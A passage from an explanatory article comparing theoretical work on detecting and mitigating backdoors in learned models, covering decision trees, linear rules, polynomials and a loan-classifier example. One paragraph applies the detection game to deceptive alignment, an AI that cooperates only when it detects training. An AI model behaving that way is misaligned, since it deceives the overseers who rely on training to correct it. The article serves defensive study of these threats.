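- In a tree with 1,000 possible end points, a random input needs 20 or more questions less than 0.1% of the time.
- If the clean tree asks $a$ questions about $x^*$ and the backdoored tree asks $b$, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. That is at least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs.
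- If the trees may disagree on only one input in $2^{40}$, about a trillion, then $a + b$ is at least 40. Since $a$ is almost always below 20, $b$ is almost always above 20.

The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 20 or more questions, after running the tree just once.

The two groups nearly reverse each other's assumptions:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | Christiano and colleagues |
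|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the population and its true labels? | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input under attack? | The attacker | Chance |
| Do the labels fit the class perfectly? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| What can the client see of the model? | Only its answers | Everything |
| Does the client have correctly labelled examples? | For some methods | No |
| What must the client achieve? | An answer that doesn't depend on the backdoor | Recognise the trigger |

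The guarantee in the 2024 definition of secure mitigation holds for every input, so it covers the edited applications of Snoogle's customers. The game better describes a trainer who must favour a randomly chosen applicant without editing the application.

Christiano and colleagues also use the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might learn to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. They acknowledge that nothing would make the trigger random in that case. They also doubt defences that train new models on the original model's answers, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They see more promise in defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, such as the question count. Access to the training process might also help, since in their circuit construction a defender who had the original secret key could easily spot the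 trigger.

### When mitigation is cheaper than training afresh

A client can always ignore the delivered model and train its own, so mitigation is only useful if it costs less.

For a linear rule with 1,000 inputs, fitting a new model takes little more than 1,000 labelled examples when the noise is small. Mitigation takes only about 300, which are used to check the suspect model's accuracy, if none of them reveals a large error. But each later prediction takes up to 6,400 runs of the model. Mitigation could make sense for a laboratory that pays a lot for each label and needs few predictions. A bank with a million applications a year would need up to 6.4 billion runs.

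The saving in data is larger for polynomials. A polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables has about 4.6 million coefficients, and learning it takes roughly that many examples. The local mitigator needs labelled examples only for the accuracy check. But the theorem requires the suspect model to be about $10^{21}$ times more precise than the corrected answers, which rules out any realistic model.

The strongest case is the global mitigator for rules that depend on only a few features. With 1,024 features, of which ten matter, about 7,700 random examples contain enough information to learn the rule to a loss of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Finding the ten features is hard, however. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can find the relevant features from random examples when their number grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the total number of features. An accurate model makes the search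 feasible even if it has a backdoor, so mitigation saves computing time here.

In this case the theorem requires the suspect model to make fewer than three mistakes per 100 million inputs. That is stricter than necessary for yes-or-no answers, because a coefficient can differ between two models by at most twice the share of inputs on which the models disagree. An error rate of about one in 6,000 is low enough to keep the list the same.

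The theorem does not cover Snoogle's loan classifier, which is wrong on 14% of inputs. Because no coefficient is larger than 1, the theorem only covers models that are wrong on at most about 0.7% of inputs, and even the looser count raises that limit only to 8.3%. Real loan applications are also far from uniformly distributed.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. They suggest looking for broader families of populations that occur in real data, and for methods that use the model's weights as well as its answers. *ServeGuard* (2026) also cites the undetectability results as a reason to move from detection to defence, but it tries to confine hidden changes in a model rather than recompute the model's answers.
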